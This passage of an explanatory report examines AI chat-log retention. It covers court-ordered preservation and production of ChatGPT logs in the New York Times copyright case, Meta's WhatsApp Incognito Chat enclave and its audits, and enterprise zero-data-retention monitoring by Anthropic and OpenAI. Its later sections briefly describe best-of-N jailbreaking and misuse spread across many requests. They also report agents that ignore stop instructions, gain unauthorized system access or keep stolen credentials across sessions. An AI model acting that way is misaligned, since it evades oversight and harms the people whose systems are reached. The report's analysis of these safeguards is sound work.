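The publishers also write that OpenAI's witness, employee Vincent Monaco, conceded that the company considered how to comply and then took no steps to do so. The public copy of the motion omits most of his words, so outsiders cannot check the publishers' description. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's June 2025 statement that it was storing the covered content in a separate, secure system. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said there was still an issue about "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with".

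The publishers also allege in the motion that OpenAI "deleted or compressed billions" of conversations, but compressed chats still exist. OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then compresses the ones it retains for long-term storage. Staff can search only limited metadata for compressed logs, such as the date of a conversation, until they decompress the text. Decompression is slow and expensive on a large scale, but a compressed copy would be much more useful than none to an investigator who needed one person's chats.

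### Twenty million conversations

A preservation order only stops a company from destroying records, and the publishers also wanted to see them. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, before agreeing to proceed with OpenAI's number. In August they chose nearly 20 million conversations from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began to retrieve them and remove identifying details.

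Samples this large make sense only because the publishers were looking for something rare. They had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations would be relevant to their request, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. A sample of 100,000 would contain one to six on average, too few to estimate reliably how often ChatGPT reproduces an article.

In its objection of November 24, 2025, OpenAI said it had offered to run search terms across the sample of 20 million conversations and produce the matches, instead of handing them all over. The publishers had refused, partly because negotiating the terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy. OpenAI replied that parties negotiate search terms all the time, and that the two sides had already done so in this case.

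Wang's *Order* of November 2025 nevertheless required OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She found that the company had not explained why removing identifying details and the court's existing confidentiality order would not protect its users enough. She also cited a lawsuit by music publishers against Anthropic, in which the court had ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the court in that case had never weighed users' privacy against the need for the evidence.

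OpenAI relied on two earlier decisions. In 2010 a federal appeals court overturned an order to give the US securities regulator thousands of wiretapped conversations, because the judge had not limited the order to relevant ones. In 2021 a judge in the same district as the OpenAI case told the parties in a suit against Noom, a weight-loss app, to find the relevant chats with search terms instead of handing over everything from a group of 2,500 users. OpenAI said its own case involved 8,000 times more conversations, but that ratio compares 20 million conversations with 2,500 people.

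In their reply of November 12, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. Wang was suspicious too, and when she refused to reconsider her order, she asked why OpenAI had paid to remove identifying details from all 20 million conversations if it had never meant to produce them all. According to OpenAI's memorandum of December 10, 2025, she also ordered the company to give the sample to a separate group of plaintiffs in the combined litigation.

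Stein upheld Wang's rulings on January 5, 2026. He wrote that they "were neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He considered users' privacy interest weaker than in the wiretap case because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

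His reasoning about voluntary disclosure is easier to accept for a saved chat than for one the user tried to delete. Users choose to send their words to OpenAI, but those who delete a conversation also make a choice about how long the company should keep it.

### From 20 million to 108 million

By early 2026 the publishers had learned that OpenAI held other collections of chats. These came from Project Giraffe, an internal effort to measure and prevent the reproduction of copyrighted text. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had assembled 78 million conversations by June 2023 and removed identifying details from them, and it had another set of 10 million. OpenAI resisted handing over the collections, calling them unrepresentative and incomplete.

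On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes them as 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block reproduction of protected books and articles. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) calls them "recently discovered" and reports that the parties were to discuss privacy safeguards at a confidential conference that Friday.

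Added to the first sample, this makes 108 million, the total that Christakis gives. OpenAI told the court that the Giraffe copies came from the same store of logs as the 20 million, so the total may count some conversations twice. It is best read as a number of records rather than distinct conversations.

Two months later, on May 18, OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million conversations had been available to them since April 2025 on a machine it had set up for inspecting training data. The publishers replied in their motion that this "makes no sense", because OpenAI had spent months arguing that releasing the same conversations would violate users' privacy.

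The Giraffe collections are also relevant to safety investigations. The publishers accuse OpenAI of telling the court that it could not search its logs for their articles when it already had tools to do so. If they are right, OpenAI could probably have searched the same conversations for a particular kind of dangerous medical advice and estimated how often ChatGPT gave it. The collections would be much less useful for learning what ChatGPT had told one named patient.

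### How far de-identification protects users

OpenAI used software to remove or mask names and other personal information before it turned over the 20 million conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the publishers work under access controls designed to stop them from copying or printing material not directly relevant to the case. The court's confidentiality order also limits what they can do with the text.

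Nobody disputes that these measures help, but the conversation itself may still reveal who wrote it. OpenAI's lawyers gave the well-known example of AOL, which released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names in August 2006. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches. Chats are often longer and more explicit than searches. A message about a rare illness, a child's school and a recent divorce might identify its writer to a neighbor even if the software had removed every name. Strangers who couldn't identify the writer would still be reading about private matters.

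OpenAI also removed too much from the sample at first. The version it delivered on December 15, 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand for each of 15.4 million logs, and called it "mind boggling". She found that OpenAI had added so many layers of redaction to the tool that the data was "unusable". The company supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say that this version still hides some of their own names and web addresses, which they need to search for.

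Because the logs are confidential, outsiders cannot test how many people in the sample a determined reader could identify. The first version clearly redacted too much for a copyright case, but that does not show that the second redacts enough to protect the users.

Protecting users' privacy would be harder in a safety investigation than in the publishers' case. To judge whether a chatbot's advice about a medicine was dangerous, an investigator might need the user's age, illnesses, other prescriptions and the date she took the dose. Those details could also identify her. In the publishers' case, the evidence is mostly their own published text, and the user's circumstances hardly matter.

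### Two ways to read the orders

The family in the timeline might take some comfort from the preservation order. OpenAI's 30-day limit is a policy, and the court suspended it over the company's strong objections. Governments can also stop deletion without a civil lawsuit. Christakis writes that their preservation requests "quietly defeat" the delete button and temporary chats.

An order has to arrive in time, however, and this one applied only to data that OpenAI had not yet deleted. If a judge issued a similar order on day 45, it could save chats that the user had deleted since about day 15. It would not bring back the temporary chat from day 0. The family would need to act within the first month, before they knew that anything had happened. (For a conversation that an enclave never stored, no date would be early enough.)

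The millions of people whose chats went into the samples have good reason to see the orders differently. The court did not suspect them of anything and was not trying to find out whether ChatGPT had harmed them. The publishers themselves estimated that at least 99.99% of the first sample had nothing to do with their articles. The users were not parties to the case, so they depended on OpenAI to argue for their privacy, and OpenAI had its own reasons to keep the logs from the people suing it.

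The need to investigate deaths and injuries does little to justify orders on this scale. An inquiry into one death would usually require one account's conversations over a few weeks or months, and a court could order OpenAI to preserve those without preserving anyone else's. Broad samples would help measure how often a model gives dangerous advice, but OpenAI's offer to search the logs itself and hand over only the matches suggests a way to do that while exposing fewer conversations. Outsiders would then have to trust the company's search, which the publishers now say they could not do.

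### The case as of November 2026

The sanctions motion asks the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to find that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying of the publishers' work, and to instruct the jury accordingly. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI answered on August 13. It called the motion an "end run around proving their case", after the company had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on producing evidence (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*).

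OpenAI's public list of events in the litigation included no ruling on sanctions as of November 25, 2026, but the list presents the company's side and could omit a decision that went against it. At the start of that month, the court also had not decided the central question of whether training on the articles was fair use. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on November 2 that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a decision on summary judgment, which could settle some or all of the claims without a trial.

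## WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, which Meta cannot read

The court could stop OpenAI from deleting conversations because OpenAI had them on its servers in readable form. On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode that lets people talk to Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp, through an enclave that Meta's staff cannot see into. Once the session ends, neither the user nor Meta has a transcript, so a court would have nothing to preserve.

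Until then, WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption didn't cover chats with Meta AI. Meta can't read messages between two people, but it could read questions to its assistant and the replies. Other companies' private modes have the same weakness. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says they "can still see the questions coming in and the answers going out". Google, for example, keeps temporary chats for up to three days, according to MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026).

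Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called Incognito Chat the first major AI product that stores no log of conversations on servers. Apple was arguably earlier, having announced a similar enclave system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. But Apple uses its system for some of the requests its devices send to Apple Intelligence, whereas Meta was applying the idea to open-ended chatbot conversations in an app that billions of people use.

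The mode supported only text at launch. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session, which the user can't reopen. In August 2026, Meta's launch page still described the feature as rolling out over the coming months.

### One request, step by step

Incognito Chat runs on Private Processing, a system Meta made public in April 2025 and first used to summarize unread messages and suggest wording. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper the company last updated on October 20, 2026, explains how the system handles a request. Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can also take ibuprofen.

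Her phone first has to show that it is running the real WhatsApp without revealing whose phone it is. It uses anonymous tokens, which Meta issues and can later recognize as valid but cannot trace to an account.

The phone then sends a connection request, which doesn't yet include her question, to a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. The relay can see the phone's IP address but not the contents of the request. It removes the address and forwards the request to a gateway at Meta, which checks the token and picks an enclave. Because the request reaches the gateway without identifying the user, a dishonest insider would find it hard to steer a particular person to a compromised machine.

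The next step is remote attestation. The enclave's AMD processor signs a report that covers the measurement of the software, a random number from the phone, and a public key that the enclave has just created. The phone checks that the number is the one it sent. It also checks that Cloudflare, another infrastructure company, has signed a record of that software version, and that the version hasn't expired or been revoked.

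If the checks succeed, the phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that only it and the enclave hold. The enclave stores nothing between requests, so the phone resends the earlier turns of the conversation with each question.

Inside the enclave, a program called the orchestrator decrypts the text and passes it to the language model (Muse Spark at launch). The orchestrator may also pass the text to safety classifiers. The models can run in separate enclaves, which check one another's software in the same way. The system also hides how much data travels to and from the classifiers, because an observer might otherwise use that amount to guess their verdicts.

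The enclave encrypts the reply, returns it through the relay or WhatsApp's chat servers, and then deletes the conversation from memory. The orchestrator has no database, and the model discards its intermediate calculations when the request finishes. After that, the only copy of the conversation is on the woman's phone, where it lasts until she ends the session.

### What Meta can still see

The table follows the same question through the relay, in the case where the model decides to search the web.

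| Who handles it | What they learn about the user | What they can read |
|---|---|---|
| Fastly's relay | The phone's IP address | Nothing |
| Meta's gateway | That a valid WhatsApp client sent a request | Nothing |
| The enclave | Whatever she mentions in the conversation | The whole conversation |
| Meta's servers outside the enclave | No identity attached to the search | The search query |
| The search engine | No identity attached to the search | The search query |

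Normally, readable words about the conversation leave the enclave only through web search. The model writes a query from the user's question and the relevant context, and the enclave sends it to Meta's ordinary servers in plain text. Meta limits the model to five queries per question, each no longer than 100 characters. The user can see the exact wording and can turn web search off. Meta might see "ibuprofen with warfarin bleeding risk" without knowing who asked. A query that mentioned a small town and an unusual accident could reveal more about the user.

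For some features, the relay doesn't carry the whole exchange. Once the gateway has picked an enclave, the phone connects directly to that enclave over Meta's network, and Meta may then see the phone's IP address. Meta still couldn't read the text, but an IP address and a time can be enough to show that a household used the service. The white paper says only that whether the phone connects directly depends on the feature. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026), a detailed account of the March version of the paper, doesn't mention the direct route.

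Engineers also need to know when the system breaks, but they can't log in to a production enclave. Its software therefore exports a small set of records, such as error types, processor load and graphics chip temperatures. A filter in the software that phones verify blocks every log line that doesn't match an approved pattern. Unfiltered application logs stay in a file inside the enclave.

These records could show an investigator that an enclave was working normally at 23:14, but not what the AI told the woman about ibuprofen. The record of software versions would be more useful. Meta logs a digest of each model and system prompt but keeps the contents private. If Meta cooperated, investigators could confirm that they were testing the version in use that night, though they would still have to guess what she typed.

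### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing before launching the first features. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings from 12 weeks of work: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational.

Several of the serious findings involved attacks that attestation would have missed. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits describes configuration files that the system loaded after taking the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run code that copied every message to another server, and the phones' checks would still have passed. The attestation report also contained no proof that it was recent, so someone who broke into an enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely to impersonate it. Meta fixed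 this by adding the random number from the phone.

Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. It explained why it left the other eight, all low-severity or informational, unfixed. Christakis and Swire write in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that Meta remediated all eight high-severity problems. That claim is slightly stronger than the tally supports, because some high-severity problems could be among the four that were only partly fixed. One high-severity problem was that outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's software and confirm that it matched what Meta runs. Trail of Bits reported progress on this but wrote that full reproducibility "remains challenging".

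The second firm, NCC Group, examined the service that summarizes WhatsApp messages. According to its *Public Report* (2025), Meta commissioned the work in late January 2025, and the report came out that August. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* says the review took 115 person-days and describes the verdict as a strong privacy posture with critical dependencies. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings. NCC Group read the source code and confirmed that the service keeps no user data between requests. It also warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta not working with Fastly, which runs the relay. If the two companies compared records, they might match an IP address to a request, though this alone wouldn't let them read it.

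Both reviews are good evidence about the system underneath Incognito Chat but weaker evidence about the chat itself, because they predate it by about nine months.

Users also have to trust the hardware makers, AMD and NVIDIA, because Meta's threat model excludes an attacker who colludes with either company. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's protection doesn't fully cover advanced physical attacks, so security at Meta's data centers matters too. On the NVIDIA chips that the white paper describes, neither the graphics memory nor the links between chips are encrypted. Meta argues in part that both are very hard to tap at the speeds involved, and that nobody sells equipment for tapping the links.

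### The public logs

Cloudflare's log is supposed to let outsiders see which software Meta has deployed. It has a separate section, called a namespace, for each kind of component, and a counter, called an epoch, that goes up by one with every signature. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 namespaces in May 2026 and found 30 still at their initial epoch and 10 uninitialized.

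This is hard to reconcile with Meta's release schedule. Meta says it publishes a new list of revoked software every three hours and updates the enclave's base software about once a week, and PPC Land's account of the March white paper gives the same figures. If the namespaces Secorizon saw were the ones in use, their counters should have been rising steadily.

TechRepublic is right that the finding doesn't show Meta could read anyone's chats. A phone doesn't need to consult the public log before it connects, because the enclave presents Cloudflare's signature directly. So the phones' checks could have worked properly even while outside researchers had nothing useful to examine.

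But the log is also meant to expose changes that Meta makes deliberately. Meta promised in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that any attempt to weaken the protection would either stop the system from working or become publicly discoverable. Meta writes the enclave's software, and Cloudflare records new versions without approving them, so Meta could release a version that kept conversations. The main safeguard would be somebody noticing, and nobody is likely to notice from a log that isn't being updated.

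A court might one day ask for such a version. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* notes that no court has yet tested the system's resistance to a subpoena. A subpoena for last month's conversation would produce nothing. If a court instead ordered Meta to start recording, Meta couldn't easily record one suspect's chats on its servers without recording many other people's, because the gateway can't match requests to the people who sent them. With ordinary saved chats, a court can limit its order to one account.

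### Changes since the launch

In September 2026, Meta extended Private Processing to its AI glasses, which need to recall earlier conversations and things the wearer has seen. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the enclave encrypts this information with a key from the user before Meta stores it. When the wearer asks about something from last week, her device supplies the key to a verified enclave, which decrypts and searches the data.

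The glasses therefore leave a record that Meta holds but can't open. With the wearer's device and her consent, an investigator might be able to recover what the assistant told her. Incognito Chat could in principle let users keep such a record, although a user who wants her questions to vanish has little reason to do so. The October white paper still describes the chat software as keeping nothing between requests.

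Meta has since made privacy a selling point more widely. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta's new motto* that the company wants privacy to be a centerpiece of new products, including its Muse assistant, and calls this a major shift for a business built on customer data.

### Safety work inside the enclave

Meta can't read an Incognito Chat, but the software in the enclave can still react to what a user writes. Christakis and Swire describe two mechanisms. The model is trained to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and to direct people who mention suicide to help. Safety classifiers can also trigger a refusal when the model would have answered. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the assistant would err on the side of refusing.

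Christakis and Swire say the classifiers are Llama Guard 2 and two related tools. They cite a Meta page about Llama 3, an older model than Muse Spark, so the current tools may differ. In the October white paper, Meta also lists separate log entries for "thresholds for integrity checks" and an "integrity database". If the log works, outsiders could see when Meta changed a threshold, but they couldn't tell from a digest whether it had become stricter or looser.

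The system can also temporarily block a user who keeps trying to get around the safeguards. This is simple within one session, because the phone sends the whole conversation with each message, including the earlier attempts, to the enclave. A block that lasted beyond the session would need a record kept elsewhere, presumably on the phone.

These tools miss the same things they miss in ordinary chatbots. Christakis and Swire mention ambiguous requests, new tricks for evading the rules, role-play that hides a real intention, and conversations that build up to harm over many turns. In an ordinary service, a person might catch some of these later. A classifier with a low threshold can flag an exchange without blocking it, and a reviewer can then read it and decide whether to warn the user, close the account or call the police.

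None of this is possible in Incognito Chat. Staff can't review a conversation, and Meta can't refer a threat to the police on its own initiative, as people argue OpenAI should have done before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A classifier's score disappears with the text, so a flag that didn't lead to a refusal has no effect.

Meta also loses the ability to learn from failures across users. If the model gave the same wrong answer about warfarin to 300 people in ordinary chats, Meta could search the logs, find all 300 and see how they had phrased the question. In Incognito Chat, it might not learn of a single case. Meta can run its own tests on the model, and it can look for the same mistakes in the Meta AI conversations it can still read, which should help to the extent that both modes use the same model. But people presumably save their most sensitive questions for the private mode, so ordinary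 chats are likely to contain fewer of the conversations that matter most.

### When a user's own report is the only way in

Users can still choose to show Meta a conversation. Christakis and Swire compare this with reporting an ordinary WhatsApp message, which encryption protects until someone who can read it sends it to the company. Meta still can't read anyone else's chats. Reporting works best when a reply is obviously wrong or offensive and the user is annoyed enough to report it immediately.

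The woman taking warfarin might not be in that position. Suppose the model's answer is that ibuprofen is fine, so she locks her phone and takes the tablets. Three days later she is in the hospital with internal bleeding. By the time she has a reason to report the answer, it no longer exists. If she had used a temporary chat in ChatGPT, OpenAI might still have had a copy for almost four more weeks.

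If she had died, her family would be even worse off, because they might not know that she had asked a chatbot anything. Even if they had her passcode, the session would have ended when the phone locked, and most phones lock automatically after a short time.

A child may be unable to judge the chatbot's advice, or may fear that reporting it would reveal her questions to her parents. An adult who has come to trust the chatbot during a crisis may not see its replies as harmful. Someone who wanted help with a crime and got it has a strong reason not to report the conversation.

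Reports are therefore likely to overrepresent mistakes that users spot immediately, which are often the less dangerous ones. Meta could learn very little about the mode's safety from a low number of reports.

Another WhatsApp feature, "Private Processing reports", might have helped. Users can turn on these reports, which stay on the phone unless the user exports them. They list each request and response with its time, along with the attestation data for the enclaves involved. A report would be much better evidence than a screenshot because it would identify the software that was running. However, the attestation covers only the software and the connection, so someone could still dispute whether the text of the conversation was genuine.

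The reports are off by default and leave out messages that are no longer available. Meta lists summaries and writing suggestions as the types of request they cover, but doesn't list Incognito Chat. A user who wants proof of what the assistant told her would be safer taking a screenshot before she closes the chat.

### Woodward's objection and Cathcart's case

On the day of the launch, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, warned in a BBC report, republished by MyJoyOnline, of a lack of accountability for what the AI tells people. The concern, according to the report, is that if neither the user nor Meta can retrieve the messages, it would be impossible to find evidence of whether someone's chats had led to harm, death or suicide.

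Woodward thinks that what people ask an AI should stay private, and he saw little risk to WhatsApp's existing security. But he argued that users have to put "a great deal of trust in the AI" to give them sound answers. With most chatbots, someone can check afterward whether the answers were sound.

"Impossible" is too strong, though not by much. The woman might have taken a screenshot or told a friend what the assistant had advised. Forensic tools might find traces on her phone, as they did when researchers searched a Windows computer for deleted ChatGPT conversations, but that result doesn't carry over automatically to a different app on a different device. Each of these depends on luck. The reliable source of a transcript in other cases is a saved chat or the company's copy, and here there is neither. (MacRumors observes that the families suing OpenAI would have far less evidence without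 the chat logs they recovered.)

In making the case for the mode, Cathcart said that many users "feel some discomfort" about giving a company personal information but still want answers about their health, relationships or money. Quartz (2026) quotes Alice Newton-Rex, WhatsApp's head of product, saying that people now bring AI "some of their most private thoughts".

Discomfort with a company keeping these conversations is reasonable, given the 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the copyright case. A company that never has the text can't hand it over in a divorce or lose it to hackers. Some people, such as a woman planning to leave a violent husband, may need that assurance before they will ask anything.

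Nobody has measured how many people get useful help from Incognito Chat that they wouldn't have sought elsewhere, or how many it harms. The number harmed will be especially hard to find. Cathcart and Woodward could both be right about the person each has in mind, because the privacy helps almost every user a little, while the missing evidence badly hurts a few of them.

Part of that problem seems avoidable. Meta could let users keep an encrypted copy that only they can open, as it does for the glasses, and suggest this when a conversation turns to medicines or self-harm. The woman in the hospital would then have the answer about ibuprofen. A saved copy would give less privacy to someone hiding her questions from a person who can unlock her phone, so keeping one would have to remain optional.

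### Is this the encrypted messaging dispute again?

Police and technology companies have argued about encryption since the 1990s. The best-known clash came in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help it open an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Law enforcement agencies call it "going dark" when they have the legal authority to read something but not the technical means. Christakis and Swire ask whether Incognito Chat restarts this argument or begins a new one.

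There is a good case for calling Incognito Chat new. When two people exchange messages on WhatsApp, Meta only carries them, but when someone talks to Meta AI, Meta's own product writes half of the conversation. A government that demanded access would be asking Meta to keep the ability to read conversations with its own chatbot, rather than to expose a conversation between other people. The encryption also means that Meta produces text it can't inspect. This has no real equivalent in ordinary messaging, where people write their own messages and know what they sent.

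The opposing view is that these decisions are familiar. A company has chosen to encrypt, users have chosen the encrypted service, and unencrypted services remain available. On this view, the deciding question is still whether the benefit to investigators justifies weakening privacy and security for the great majority of users, whose conversations do not interest the police.

WhatsApp's history supports Meta's choice. Christakis and Swire argue that an encrypted messaging app's existing promise of privacy extends to a chatbot inside it. An assistant that sent readable questions to Meta's servers would weaken that promise in a way many users wouldn't notice. The provider of a standalone chatbot such as ChatGPT has made no such promise, so it can choose whether to encrypt conversations.

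Christakis and Swire acknowledge that the analogy with end-to-end encryption isn't exact. In a conversation between two people, the ends are their phones, but in Incognito Chat one end is hardware in Meta's data center, and the protection depends on the chip's manufacturer and on Meta's software. They still consider this design the closest available equivalent for a service that has to do its computing on a server.

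Swire and his co-authors have long argued that police exaggerate the "going dark" problem. Encryption may hide a suspect's messages, but investigators can now use location records, device data, facial recognition and cloud backups that earlier generations didn't have. Christakis and Swire apply the same reasoning to Incognito Chat and conclude that it removes one source of evidence but leaves many others.

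That argument is persuasive when the police are investigating a person, because someone who plans an attack usually travels, buys things and contacts other people, all of which leave records. It is much less persuasive when the question is what the chatbot did. Location data could show that the woman went to a pharmacy, and her bank records could show that she bought ibuprofen, but neither would show that Meta AI had told her it was safe.

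Encrypted messaging also leaves the recipient with a copy, but Incognito Chat does not. If a man sends a threat over WhatsApp, the person he threatened normally has it on her phone and can take it to the police. In Incognito Chat, the user's messages go to an enclave that erases them, and the user's phone deletes both sides of the conversation when the session ends. For investigating harm by the chatbot, this difference seems more important than whether Meta can read the messages in transit.

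Meta's approach to encryption differs across its products. On May 8, 2026, five days before announcing Incognito Chat, Meta removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages. The company said few people had used it. Some outside analysts suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups, who had warned that encryption would hide the sexual abuse of children.

If Incognito Chat keeps its present design, Christakis and Swire expect accountability to move to an earlier stage. A regulator couldn't ask why Meta had ignored a particular conversation, but it could ask how the company trained the model to refuse, where it set the classifiers' thresholds and how it tested them. (They also expect the change to reduce Meta's legal exposure, since many lawsuits depend on what a provider knew.) Without opening anyone's chat, a regulator could also require tests with invented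 patients before each new model goes into the enclave. These tests could show how often Meta AI gives dangerous advice about warfarin.

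## Zero data retention for businesses: Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers

Well before Meta launched Incognito Chat, businesses could keep their conversations out of an AI company's records through zero data retention (ZDR). In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, stopped offering ZDR for its most capable models because it wanted to look for attacks spread over many requests. By late November both Anthropic and OpenAI had introduced systems in which the business stores the conversations and automated software checks them for misuse. An investigator would then have to get the transcript from the business that used the model, because the AI company no longer has it.

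### Why businesses ask for it

A bank or a hospital is mostly protecting other people's secrets, whereas someone who opens a temporary chat is usually protecting their own. OpenAI says the material its customers handle includes health data, financial records, confidential business plans and proprietary research.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on September 1, 2026, reports what more than 100 businesses told the company. Each time another firm stores their sensitive data, the businesses have to notify their own customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Rules also limit who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. The businesses' own staff have the training and clearance to read it, which an AI company's safety reviewers may lack.

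ZDR also kept these customers' conversations out of reach of the preservation order of May 2025.

The name "zero data retention" (ZDR) is a little misleading. The AI consultancy Convective, in its article *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, describes ZDR as one name for several separate promises, each with its own conditions. For example, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, one API feature stores conversations until the customer deletes them, even if the customer has ZDR.

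### Misuse spread over many requests

Under ZDR, safety classifiers can check each request only in isolation, because nobody at the provider has kept last week's requests for comparison.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what this can miss, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each request looks like ordinary research by itself, but together they may point to a planned cyberattack.

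Network defenders ask these questions too, often in the same week, so the combination is only a reason to look more closely. Anthropic accepts that human review of flags still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, so it matters who is allowed to read the conversations behind a flag.

One of Anthropic's examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each variation had a 1% chance of success, sending 300 would give about a 95% chance that at least one works. To stop the attack, a classifier that checks each request separately has to be right every time, whereas one that checks them together could detect the repetition early.

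Stolen accounts are another problem. Someone using a bank's stolen credentials may send requests that would be normal for another customer but unusual for that bank. Anthropic says such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring the traffic.

Both companies also worry about AI agents doing things nobody intended. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents.

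*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an operation targeted about 50 organizations. An AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, so no single session contained the whole attack.

These examples make it plausible that checking requests one by one misses serious misuse. They don't show how much it misses, and neither company's announcement gives a figure for that or for how many attacks could be found by storing data for a month. But some kind of stored record seems unavoidable. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research points out that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it stores some information over time. Anthropic and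 OpenAI agree on that, but at first they disagreed about who should keep the record.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and all their replies, for 30 days. The two share an underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models subject to the rule, now also includes versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each and describes the 30 days as a minimum.

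The rule affected only organizations that had ZDR. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations, and businesses could still use older Claude models without retention if they did that work in a separate workspace.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default none of its staff can read the stored text. Only a small set of approved reviewers can review a conversation, and only through "a controlled access path", for example after an automated system has flagged it for potential harm. A tamper-proof log, which the reviewers cannot suppress, records each review. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access to their data.

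Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged the conversation or the law requires the company to keep it.

The first version of this page, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* from June, was stricter in a few places. It allowed employees to see a conversation on only two grounds, a flag for potential serious harm or the customer's written request. The current page gives a flag only as an example and drops the word "serious". According to the June page, the reviewers' software also prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading text, which the current page doesn't mention. In June, a conversation could be kept beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation. Now a flag is enough, though *Covered Models* still refers to an investigation. The newer wording gives customers less to hold Anthropic to, though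 it doesn't prove that the company's reviewers behave any differently.

The rule was useful to investigators because it left a second, full copy of the conversation outside the control of the business that had used the model. Anthropic held this copy for customers who bought access directly. If a customer used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, which resell access, Amazon or Google held it.

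In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI announced a different approach a week later, and on September 1 Anthropic announced an alternative of its own.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's alternative is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic says it designed the system through conversations with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider systemically important globally, so the work presumably began before OpenAI's announcement.

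A business that turns on all the options stores its prompts and Claude's replies in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems then analyze a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies. The business's security team collects the alert, looks up the conversations in its own storage and decides what to do.

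According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the text reaches the customer's storage, and none of their staff can review it. For customers on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, and the data stays in that provider's environment.

Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, described the arrangement from the customer's side: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." (Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* carries his comments.)

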